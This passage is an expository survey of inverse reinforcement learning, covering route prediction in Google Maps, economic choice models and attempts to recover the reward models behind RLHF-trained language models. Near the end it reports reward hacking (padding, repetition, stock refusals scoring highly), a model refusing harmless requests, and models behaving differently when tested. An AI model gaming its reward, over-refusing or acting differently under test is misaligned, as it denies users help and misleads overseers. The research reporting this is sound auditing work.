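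In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume that demonstrators are optimal. Each demonstrator instead has a declared limit on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The learner discards every reward function under which any demonstrator's shortfall would exceed their limit. If the limits are correct, the true reward function is never discarded, and adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of remaining candidates or leave it unchanged.

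Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards are nearly correct about the best policy if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy and the demonstrators' declared limits are small. Another of their conditions doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, but the demonstrators must together expose the faults of every seriously wrong reward. Suppose two drivers make the same two-leg journey, and each loses at most a minute compared with the best trip. A driver who copied one of them on the first leg and the other on the second would lose at most two minutes, even though nobody demonstrated that combination. The opposite combination has the same limit, so these constraints alone don't show which is better.

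A reward with the same value everywhere also satisfies any set of limits, because it makes every demonstrator optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the rewards that satisfy the limits, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline known to be worse, such as acting at random.

They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The score was the return that the truly optimal policy would lose under the learned reward, so lower is better. The method's score fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. Maximum entropy IRL, which treated every demonstrator as equally noisy, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high rewards to frequent actions and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given portal.

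A reward with the same value everywhere would get a perfect zero on this score, so the score measures whether the learned reward is compatible with the best policy, not whether it resembles the true reward. An experiment with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, avoided this problem. Five simulated demonstrators could each use one of five arithmetic tools, and the learned model had to score a correct answer above one with at most one error. A constant reward would be right half the time. Kim and colleagues' method was right 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, so it usually scored the flawed answer higher.

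The method needs correct limits but no formula for human error. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes almost nothing. In the grid experiment, Kim and colleagues set every limit to 0.1. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking the learned reward's performance on validation data.

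## How well does it work on the recorded behaviour of real people?

Most of the demonstrators so far were programs whose rewards the experimenters had chosen. The true reward function of a commuter or a doctor is unknown, so researchers who apply IRL to recorded human behaviour judge it mainly by its predictions, usually of choices held out from the training data. In a few cases they could compare the predictions with what people did after their circumstances changed.

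### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) learned a reward function for drivers around the world from trips that people made with Google Maps navigation running. Rawat and Rust, in their August 2026 survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, still describe this as the largest published real-world application of IRL.

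The states are about 200 million road segments, and each action is a turn from one segment onto another. The reward for a segment is zero or negative, and the best route is the one with the highest total reward. Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million routes and tested on 10 million others, splitting two weeks of trips by date. The average drive was 9.7 km and crossed about 100 segments.

A reward function is more practical than a copied policy here because every trip can have a different destination. A table of actions would need a separate entry for each combination of current segment and destination, which multiplies its size by 200 million. A learned reward function needs only one value per segment. In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023), the system computes these values in advance, and a fast search algorithm then finds the route with the highest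 total reward for each request. This is a limited form of transfer, to new destinations on the same roads.

The planning method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), reduces the computation needed for training. Maximum entropy IRL evaluates every possible route to the destination after each change to the reward. RHIP evaluates all the possibilities only for the next $H$ segments, and assumes that the traveller then follows the single best route. With $H=1$, RHIP is the Boltzmann-rational model, and with no limit on $H$ it is the maximum entropy model. With a horizon of 10, RHIP gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

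Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing all the options nearby and approximating the rest. In EconIRL's simulations, the best-fitting horizon recovers how far a simulated traveller looks ahead. In Google Maps, though, the models were almost equally accurate. With the most detailed reward, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted 49.9% of drives in nine test cities exactly, the maximum entropy model 50.1% and RHIP 50.3%. Two behavioural models can imply different rewards for the same behaviour, as they did for the driver choosing a parking space, and such small differences in accuracy give little reason to prefer one model's reward.

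Google's existing method scored routes by combining predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Its best-scoring route matched the driver's real route exactly on 42.8% of trips worldwide. The learned reward raised this to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. Choosing the fastest route matched 38.9%. Many of the predictions that weren't exact still partly matched the real route. The learned reward also raised the average overlap between predicted and real routes, measured as the share of segments in either route that were in both, from 69% to 72%.

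Most of the gain came from using IRL at all, and little of it from the new planning method. In the nine test cities, RHIP improved on the next-best IRL method by 0.4% (p = 0.051). Barnes and colleagues also report a 24% gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers, again from the test cities, since they had no worldwide data on two-wheelers. The hand-tuned penalties were a weak baseline for two-wheelers, as they matched slightly fewer trips than the fastest route did.

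The recorded trips may also reflect more than the travellers' preferences, since everyone in the data was using navigation and some people presumably took a route because the app suggested it. Barnes reports improvements for users in live A/B experiments, which compare users who get the new routes with users who get the old ones, but gives no figures.

### Road preferences and map errors

Barnes and colleagues compared several forms of reward in the nine test cities, which shows where the extra accuracy came from. The table gives the results for driving with RHIP. The last column expresses the average log-probability of the test trips as a probability.

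| Form of the reward | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches | Typical probability given to a real trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned costs | – | 42.7% | – |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 1 in 51 |
| Neural network on road features | 144,000 | 46.3% | 1 in 36 |
| One free parameter per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 1 in 400 billion |
| Neural network and segment parameters | 360 million | 50.3% | 1 in 18 |

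The neural network uses properties such as distance, speed limit, surface and road type, so what it learns can apply to new roads. It accounts for 3.5 of the 7.6 percentage points gained over the hand-tuned costs. Adding the segment parameters accounts for the rest. A segment parameter reflects only that drivers use a particular stretch of road more or less than its features would predict, so it can't apply to a new one.

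The choice of score also matters a lot when judging the model with only segment parameters. It predicted the driver's exact route more often than the neural network did, but when a driver took a different route from the one it predicted, it could assign that route a probability near zero. Exact matches are a sensible score for Google, which needs only the best route. But the model would give a badly wrong estimate of how strongly drivers prefer one road to another.

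Some of the largest segment parameters in the learned reward correct mistakes in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because it has a gate. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly go through it, but the old routing costs produced a long detour along a narrow road. The model learned a large positive adjustment for the gated segment. In Spokane, it learned a large negative one for a road that the map wrongly showed as open to cars. Barnes and colleagues found the Spokane case, and a similar one in Syracuse, by looking for the largest segment parameters in each region.

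The drivers in Nottingham knew they could get through the gate, but the learner's model of the environment was wrong about this. The learner therefore explained their behaviour with a reward for using the gate, although no driver likes the gate itself. Skalse and Abate warn about this kind of error, which arises when the assumed environment differs from the real one. The learned reward improves the routes while the gate stays open, but it would keep sending drivers there if someone locked it.

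Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain noisy and suboptimal routes, and that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

### Using one city's reward in another

Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region, then tested some of them in other regions. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with using the reward learned in the test region.

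| Reward learned in | Barcelona | Enschede | Nottingham | Strasbourg | Syracuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.0 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −3.7 | −9.1 |
| Enschede | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Nottingham | +0.4 | −2.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Strasbourg | +0.4 | −3.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Syracuse | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 | 0.0 |

The average drop is 2.5. Barnes and colleagues attribute the drops to local preferences, which may be part of the reason. But the reward learned from Barcelona did badly in every other city, while the other cities' rewards worked almost as well in Barcelona as its own. If drivers in Barcelona simply had unusual tastes, rewards from elsewhere should fail there too. Perhaps some kinds of road are so rare around Barcelona that its trips provide little evidence of how drivers value them, in which case a badly estimated weight could do a lot of harm in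 Syracuse without doing any in Barcelona.

### Taxis in Porto

A good prediction score means little without a simple rule to compare it with. For taxi trips in Porto, *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the rule that drivers take the shortest route. The road network has 292,604 segments. The reward is a weighted sum of 14 features that describe each segment's number of lanes, road type, speed limit and tolls, each multiplied by the segment's length.

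That rule predicted a median of 50.5% of a trip's length correctly, compared with 31.4% for the approximate maximum entropy algorithm from 2008 and 27.1% for random reward weights. The exact version of the algorithm did better than the shortest route on this measure. It also came closer to the real trips' features, with a median distance of 0.84 km compared with 0.995 km for the shortest route. The feature distance for the 2008 algorithm was 178 km. Given how the features are defined, its predicted routes must typically have been more than 80 km long, although the longest real trip was 29 km.

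Both versions used the same data, features and behavioural model, so the accuracy of the computation made the difference between a reward that beat the simple rule and one that was almost useless.

### Pedestrians and drivers in simulators

IRL doesn't always beat copying either. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. They tested each method on maps and traffic scenarios left out of training.

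SC-AIRL is based on the suspicion that standard adversarial IRL (AIRL) does badly on human data partly because it assumes that people plan ahead without limit. It trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the learned reward over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything after that. Another network sets the weight of each policy in each state, so the model can represent someone who looks far ahead on an empty road but only a little way ahead near a car.

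In the table, accuracy is how often a method's most likely action was the one the person took. Log-likelihood is the average log-probability of the person's actual action. The outcome gap compares how often a simulated agent succeeded with how often the person did, where success means crossing the road or overtaking every car.

| Method | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: log-likelihood | Crossing: outcome gap | Motorway: accuracy | Motorway: log-likelihood | Motorway: outcome gap |
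|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | −0.95 | 0.190 | 79.4% | −0.62 | 0.141 |
| Time-to-collision rule | 48.5% | −1.17 | 0.514 | 79.4% | −0.67 | 0.146 |
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | −15.67 | 0.280 | 62.9% | −4.42 | 0.123 |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | −1.58 | 0.178 | 71.8% | −1.51 | 0.119 |

Limited foresight improved AIRL's accuracy by nine or ten percentage points, but behaviour cloning still predicted the next action better, and on the motorway so did a simple rule based on the time left before a collision. IRL looks worse on log-likelihood than on accuracy. People had five possible actions in each task, and a model that gives each action a 20% chance scores −1.61. SC-AIRL did only slightly better, and standard AIRL did far worse because it often assigned almost all the probability to the wrong action.

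IRL was slightly better at matching human outcomes. SC-AIRL's agents came closest to people's success rates in both tasks, although their lead over cloning was small in the crossing task. An agent that copies single actions well can still drift from human behaviour over a whole episode.

The rewards that AIRL and SC-AIRL learned were much more alike than their predictions. The rewards had a correlation of 0.75 for the crossing task and 0.86 for the motorway, close to the correlation between two training runs of the same method. The better predictions therefore seem to come mostly from a better model of planning. The agreement between the rewards is only modest evidence that they are right, since both methods used the same data and the same adversarial approach. Even two runs of SC-AIRL on the crossing data had a correlation of 0.80, so one run's reward left about a third of the variation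 in the other's unexplained.

The learned reward is more than a restatement of the policy. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation, by part of the road and distance to the nearest car. The learned reward was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten, but in six of them people waited more often than they stepped forward. This makes sense if stepping forward is good in itself but sometimes leads to being hit by a car.

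Kim and colleagues used questionnaires to check their results against something other than the recorded behaviour. On the motorway, people who described themselves as more impulsive changed their planning depth more when they were close to another car, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for their task scores. But the reproducibility of this measure of planning depth between training runs was only 0.17 to 0.28, so the correlation needs to be confirmed in new people.

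### Other people, other weeks and other patients

A harder test is to predict the behaviour of someone who wasn't in the training data. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for arm movements, using weights learned from ten reaches by one person to predict how a second person would move. The predicted movements looked similar to the real ones and reached the same targets, though the joint speeds didn't always match. The paper describes this test as preliminary.

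*Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a model of household cooling on two-week periods before and after the months it was trained on. These periods were kept close to the training months so that people's behaviour could be assumed unchanged. Such a test can detect whether a model has memorised its training data, but the conditions are too similar to show much about transfer.

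In medicine, researchers use clinicians' past decisions as demonstrations. For patients on ventilators, the reward might assign weights to stable vital signs, oxygen levels and time on the machine. According to *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, this approach assumes that clinicians' decisions are optimal or nearly so and follow one coherent reward, and it needs records that cover enough of those decisions.

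Predicting clinicians' decisions accurately would not show that those decisions were good for patients. A learned reward can't separate what clinicians want from what they mistakenly believe about a treatment, just as the Google Maps reward couldn't separate a preference for the gate from the knowledge that it was open. According to *Smart Imitator*, early imitation methods copied every decision as if it were optimal, while later ones copied only the decisions that led to good outcomes. Selecting by outcome would include too many treatments suited to mild illness, because patients with mild illness often recover whatever their doctor does. Deaths are also rare and may come long after a decision, which makes it hard to tell which decisions mattered.

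### The same inference in economics

Economists were inferring reward functions from behaviour before IRL had a name. They call the general approach structural estimation, and the branch closest to IRL is called dynamic discrete choice. The bus-engine problem comes from John Rust's 1987 study of when Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, chose to replace engines. A new engine costs money now but lowers running costs later, so a model that treats each choice in isolation can't explain his decisions.

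Rust therefore extended McFadden's model of choice among alternatives to a sequence of decisions in a Markov decision process. Zurcher sometimes kept one engine and replaced another at the same mileage. Rust explained this by assuming that Zurcher knew things about each bus that were missing from the records. The reward for an action has a part the observer can model and a part only the decision-maker sees:

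$$r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$$

Zurcher always picks the action that is best overall, but the choice looks random to someone who can't see $\varepsilon$. If the hidden parts follow an extreme value distribution and are drawn afresh each time, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the maximum causal entropy model. The number $\sigma$, which sets the size of the hidden parts, takes the place of $\alpha$.

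Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own choices, and the economic model has a more natural interpretation. In the parking example, a maximum causal entropy driver added $\ln 2$ to the value of the turn that led to two equal spaces. In Rust's model, the driver will notice on arrival that one space is in the shade or easier to get into, and will take the better one, so having two spaces is worth $\ln 2$ more on average than having one.

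The two readings fit any record of behaviour equally well, however long it is, but they can lead to opposite advice. One example is the driver who chooses route A on 73% of trips, with rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B and $\sigma = 1$. If the trips on route B are mistakes, the driver's average reward is 0.73 per trip, and a car that always took route A would raise it by 0.27. If the driver has good reasons for taking B on those days, such as an errand, the hidden rewards bring the average up to $\ln(e^1+e^0) \approx 1.31$, and a car that always took route A would lower it by 0.31.

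Economists have also found ways to avoid solving the whole decision problem again for every candidate reward. A method that Hotz and Miller published in 1993 first estimates how often people choose each action in each state. To value keeping a bus engine, for example, it uses the observed frequency of later replacements instead of computing the best replacement policy. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, most of the computation is done only once. However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over to the reward.

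### Which forecasts the data can support

The two fields also share the problem of ambiguity. Economists often remove it by assuming they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still give wrong rewards and forecasts.

Economists also usually assume that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. Choices alone can't separate beliefs from preferences, but they can reveal one when the other is known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that takes the reward as known (1 for winning a game, 0 for losing) and infers what servers believe about their chances with each kind of serve.

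Most of this work is meant to predict what people would do under a policy nobody has tried. Denmark, for instance, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records can't show directly what a lower tax would do. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danes' preferences for cars and used them to simulate other tax rates. They forecast that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

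Ambiguity about the reward affects only some forecasts. Suppose two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, and the government adds a known payment for a certain action. The payment is the same under both functions, so they still differ only by potential shaping and predict the same new behaviour. In the four-state world, a payment of 2 for going right makes right worth 2 and left worth 1 under both the original and the shaped reward. Forecasts about taxes, tolls and subsidies can therefore be correct even if the learned reward isn't the true one, as long as the model has the right exchange rate between money and everything else. But the two functions may predict different behaviour under a policy that changes where actions lead, such as closing a road.

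### Forecasts that reality tested

In 1972, before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) began running trains around San Francisco, Daniel McFadden's team surveyed commuters and estimated how they weighed travel time, cost and other features of cars and buses. McFadden's Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2001), reports that the team then predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, and 6.2% did. The official forecast had been 15%.

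No commuter in the 1972 survey had ever taken BART to work, so the forecast depended on describing the train by the same features as the car and the bus. A reward that gave one number to "car" and another to "bus" could not have predicted how many people would take the train, just as the segment parameters in Google Maps cannot predict the use of a newly built road. But the result is a single percentage for a whole group, so errors about individual commuters can cancel out. McFadden said that the team had been lucky to come so close, given the forecast's margin of error.

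Todd and Wolpin ran a stricter test in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). The programme, PROGRESA, paid poor families whose children attended school. The government introduced it first in a randomly chosen group of villages, so comparing these with the remaining villages shows the programme's real effect. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and family size using only data from before the payments began, and then used it to predict the payments' effect.

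None of the families in their data had received the subsidy, but the choices of families facing different child wages showed how they traded money against schooling. Children who go to school give up the wage they could have earned, so a payment for attending has much the same effect as a lower wage. The predicted effects on attendance tracked those in the experiment.

This is good evidence that the model was right about how these families traded off money against schooling, at payments of roughly this size, because an error there would have made it mispredict their response to the subsidy. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the rest of the recovered preferences. The subsidy was an added payment for a particular action, and a shaped reward predicts the response to that kind of change as well as the true reward does. A model could pass this test and still be wrong about how much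 parents value education itself, or about what they would do if a new road put a secondary school within reach.

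## Can it recover what a language model was trained to do?

Researchers can't look up the true reward function of a taxi driver in Porto, and simulated demonstrators with known rewards mostly perform simple tasks. Language models are an unusual test because their behaviour is complex, yet researchers can know the reward behind part of it. Developers often train a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate network, the reward model, scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anyone who runs this training has the reward model and can check whether IRL reconstructs it from the trained model's text.

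### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an MDP. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

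Each action therefore has only one outcome, which the observer knows, so S'-redistribution causes no ambiguity. Potential shaping still does, because it can move reward from one token to another. For example, the reward for a polite answer could come at the first polite word or at the end. Researchers can avoid this by treating the whole answer as a single action. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *IR³* that behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, if the reward's scale is known.

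RLHF also comes with a behavioural model. It usually trades reward against staying close to the model as it was before this training, $\pi_0$. With a weight of $\alpha$ on staying close, the ideal trained model $\pi_E$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(R(x,y)/\alpha\right)$$

This is the maximum entropy formula with the earlier model in place of uniform randomness. Rearranging it gives the reward:

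$$R(x,y) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

If training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the first answer's reward is higher by $\alpha \ln 4 \approx 1.4\alpha$. Anyone who can read the probabilities before and after training could compute this difference without an IRL algorithm, provided that training reached its optimum.

Without the earlier model, the observer can't separate the effect of RLHF from what the model learned before it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that a language model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, are the optimal Q-values of an IRL problem if the training text is nearly optimal. A reward can be derived directly from these logits, but it is equivalent to the logarithm of the token's probability, so it adds no information beyond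 the policy.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The reward models in RLHF don't come from demonstrations. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns scores $r$ that make those picks probable:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this as an inverse problem in the IRL sense, because the aim is to obtain a reward for training, not to explain anyone's behaviour. A comparison also shows which option the person turned down, whereas in IRL the researcher has to assume which options a demonstrator considered, as in Freedman and colleagues' shopper example.

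Attempts to reconstruct a model's reward blur this distinction. They typically pair an answer from the trained model with one from the earlier model and learn a reward that scores the first higher, even though nobody compared the two answers. The behavioural model justifies this. Given answers $A$ and $B$, one from each model, the odds that $A$ came from the trained model are $e^{(R_A-R_B)/\alpha}$. A classifier trained to identify which answer came from which model therefore learns the reward, apart from its scale and the constant for each prompt.

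### Rebuilding a toxicity reward

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The true reward model was a classifier that gives toxic text a low score. The paper's maximum-margin method adds a single trainable layer to a frozen language model and trains that layer to score non-toxic text as far above toxic text as possible, giving double weight to pairs scored in the wrong order.

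In a toy version, a model completed short sentences with an adjective, and each pair consisted of its outputs before and after RLHF. For the main experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues instead used 1,500 online comments, half of them labelled toxic, because they wanted "perfect demonstrations". This is close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier, since the labels already separate good examples from bad ones.

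The headline accuracies, 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, measure agreement with human labels. The error rates in the appendix imply accuracies of about 75% and 85% on the test comments. The appendix also reports that the larger model's reward agreed with the true reward model on 72.0% of test comments. A failed reward that classified every comment as non-toxic agreed on 64.2%.

When the two rewards disagreed, the recovered one matched the human label slightly more often, on 14.6% of all comments against 13.4%. This would help a toxicity filter, but a reconstruction should reproduce the true reward's mistakes, which an auditor would most want to find. For example, the true reward model gave a score of +1.28 to a comment that told someone to stop editing a page and ended in an insult. The recovered reward gave it −8.74, and still gave −2.27 after the researchers removed the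 insult. An auditor relying on the recovered reward would miss the true reward's mistake on this comment.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used each recovered reward for a new round of RLHF. In the smaller model, RLHF reduced the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7% with the true reward and to 6.2% with the recovered reward. The larger model is a poor test, because even the true reward reduced the probability only from 23.7% to 22.2%. When the demonstrations came from an RLHF run that had barely changed the model's toxicity, the recovered reward for the smaller model missed every toxic comment.

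To study non-identifiability, Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward from each of 60 passes through training. Eight of these rewards classified comments about equally well but gave very different scores. Some heavily penalised toxic text, while others strongly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because each version could reflect a different human preference. But RLHF used a single reward model, so the variety comes from the fitting procedure and isn't evidence of different preferences.

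### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Beigi and colleagues tested reconstruction more directly, with five known reward models and the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2. For each of about 50,000 prompts, they took one answer from the model after RLHF and four from the model before it. They then trained a new network to pick out the answer from the trained model:

$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is from the trained model}) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

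The method needs only samples from the two models, not their probabilities. Beigi and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with the true ones, then trained new models from the same starting point on the recovered rewards. The last column of the table shows how GPT-4 judged each new model's answers against those of the original RLHF model, with 50% meaning that neither was better.

| True reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Overlap in top 10% of answers | Win rate of retrained model |
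|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

This is much better evidence of recovery than agreement with human labels. The overlap among the highest-scoring answers matters most for retraining, because training pushes a model towards them.

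The recovered rewards still ranked about one pair in seven incorrectly. The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and stayed there with 100,000. Doubling the size of the reward network made no difference either. In theory, unlimited data from an ideal demonstrator would determine the reward except for its scale and a constant for each prompt. One likely reason for the remaining error is that real RLHF stops short of its optimum, so the trained model doesn't quite follow the assumed formula.

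Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a reward model, matched the RLHF-trained model slightly better than training on the recovered reward did. The model's average true reward was 2.15 before RLHF and 4.55 after it. The average was 4.52 with DPO, 4.41 with the recovered reward and 3.78 with plain imitation.

A separate reward is useful because researchers can analyze its components. Beigi and colleagues split the reward network's internal activity into simpler features and looked for those that were unusually active in known cases of reward hacking, where an answer scores highly without being good. One set of features responded to padding and repetition, another to stock refusals. Training the model to avoid such features cut its refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while it still refused about 90% of harmful ones. The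 method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking to start with, so it's less useful for finding unanticipated kinds.

### A range of rewards instead of one

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards, so that the auditor can see how uncertain the reward remains given the data. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model. They begin with a wide range of possible weights and narrow it over five rounds of new pairs. Each pair again has one answer from the model before RLHF and one from the model after it.

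When the true reward was a toxicity classifier, the average recovered reward scored the trained model's text higher in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When the true reward measured helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both models.

A narrower distribution isn't necessarily more accurate. Five rounds shrank the range of plausible weights enormously compared with a single round, but accuracy on pairs went from 76.0% to 75.2%. The distribution describes uncertainty about the weights, but it assumes that a weighted sum of these features can express the true reward. If it can't, more data will narrow the distribution around a wrong answer.

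The recovered rewards differed in ways that showed up in retraining but not in their accuracy on pairs. A model trained on the first-round reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

The distribution also helped to detect unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, disagreement among the plausible rewards distinguished an affected output from a clean one in 86–88% of random pairs, while a toxicity score did little better than chance. Such disagreement can warn an auditor that a text is unlike the training data, but it can't reveal an error that all the plausible rewards share.

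### Models with unknown rewards

An outside auditor usually has neither the reward model nor the model from before RLHF. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead used a behavioural model from research on human politeness, in which a speaker weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to care about both. They asked commercial language models which of eight replies someone would give about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and inferred the weights from the answers.

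The models' training rewards were unknown, but the researchers could check the method by telling the models which goal to pursue. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' inferred weights as expected, and more than they shifted people's. This is good evidence that the method can detect a change in a known goal, in a task where the researchers chose the possible goals and replies in advance. In open models, the choice of base model seemed to affect the weights more than the choice of feedback data, so a reward model may explain only part of a language model's behavior.

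All these methods also assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual identifiability results do not apply if the model's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. A reward inferred from tests could then fit every test answer and still mispredict what the model does elsewhere.

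### IRL as a training method

Developers can also use IRL to train a language model on good examples, and the quality of the model's output then matters more than the accuracy of the recovered reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples is behaviour cloning, because it makes each demonstrated token more probable given the text before it. When the model later generates text on its own, an early mistake can leave it continuing from text unlike its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

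Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn so that it adds one term to the usual loss for each token:

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\left(\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, v(s')\right)^2$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, and it is the only term left when $\lambda = 0$. The expression in brackets is the reward from Cao and colleagues' formula with $\alpha = 1$, so the second term penalises large rewards. The second term also links each token to the value of the text that follows. The model doesn't have to generate text during training, and for the smallest model each update took only about 4% longer than in ordinary fine-tuning.

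In tests on summarising, translation and school mathematics, with models of up to 3 billion parameters, IRL improved performance slightly and increased the variety of answers by more. GAIL, the adversarial method, was harder to use because it had to start from a model that had already had ordinary fine-tuning, and it was very difficult to stabilise on Google's PaLM 2.

Nobody knows the true reward behind these human-written examples, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the learned rewards with standard measures of task performance. The rank correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translation and only 0.17 for mathematics. Rewards from ordinary fine-tuning had correlations close to zero. The learned rewards contain some information about quality, but summaries were scored by their overlap with a reference text, which is not the writer's goal.

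Later methods use the learned reward to train models. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for individual reasoning steps, argues that inferring a reward is useful even when imitation is possible, because developers can combine it with other rewards to teach a model abilities that the expert lacks. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) used 4,000 demonstrations written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rather than by humans. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the answers of the model being trained, Qwen2.5-3B, and the classifier's score becomes the reward. The table shows how often a judge model preferred Qwen2.5-3B's answers after this training to its answers before.

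| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED with a fixed reward | 58.1% |

The gain over DPO is modest and didn't fully carry over to another model, Gemma 3-4B. There, fine-tuning followed by PARED won 61.8% of comparisons, compared with 75.9% for fine-tuning followed by training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings.

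PARED's best result depended on refitting the classifier as the language model changed. With a fixed reward, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, because the classifier had learned that longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations. By the end, a randomly chosen demonstration outscored a randomly chosen answer from the model only 8% of the time. Removing length from the features largely solved the problem, and the fixed reward then reached 83.7%. Diwan and colleagues criticised adversarial IRL because it also depends on the current policy.

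## What would show that it can learn human values?

The school-subsidy experiment tested one trade-off, between money and schooling, in one group of families. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the first IRL papers with Andrew Ng, hopes that machines can learn human preferences much more generally. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he argues that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives, because people can rarely write down everything they want. Machines should instead pursue people's preferences, start out uncertain about them, and learn about them from human behaviour. He defines behaviour broadly, to include choices, inaction, requests, commands, artifacts and social structures.

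### Assistance games

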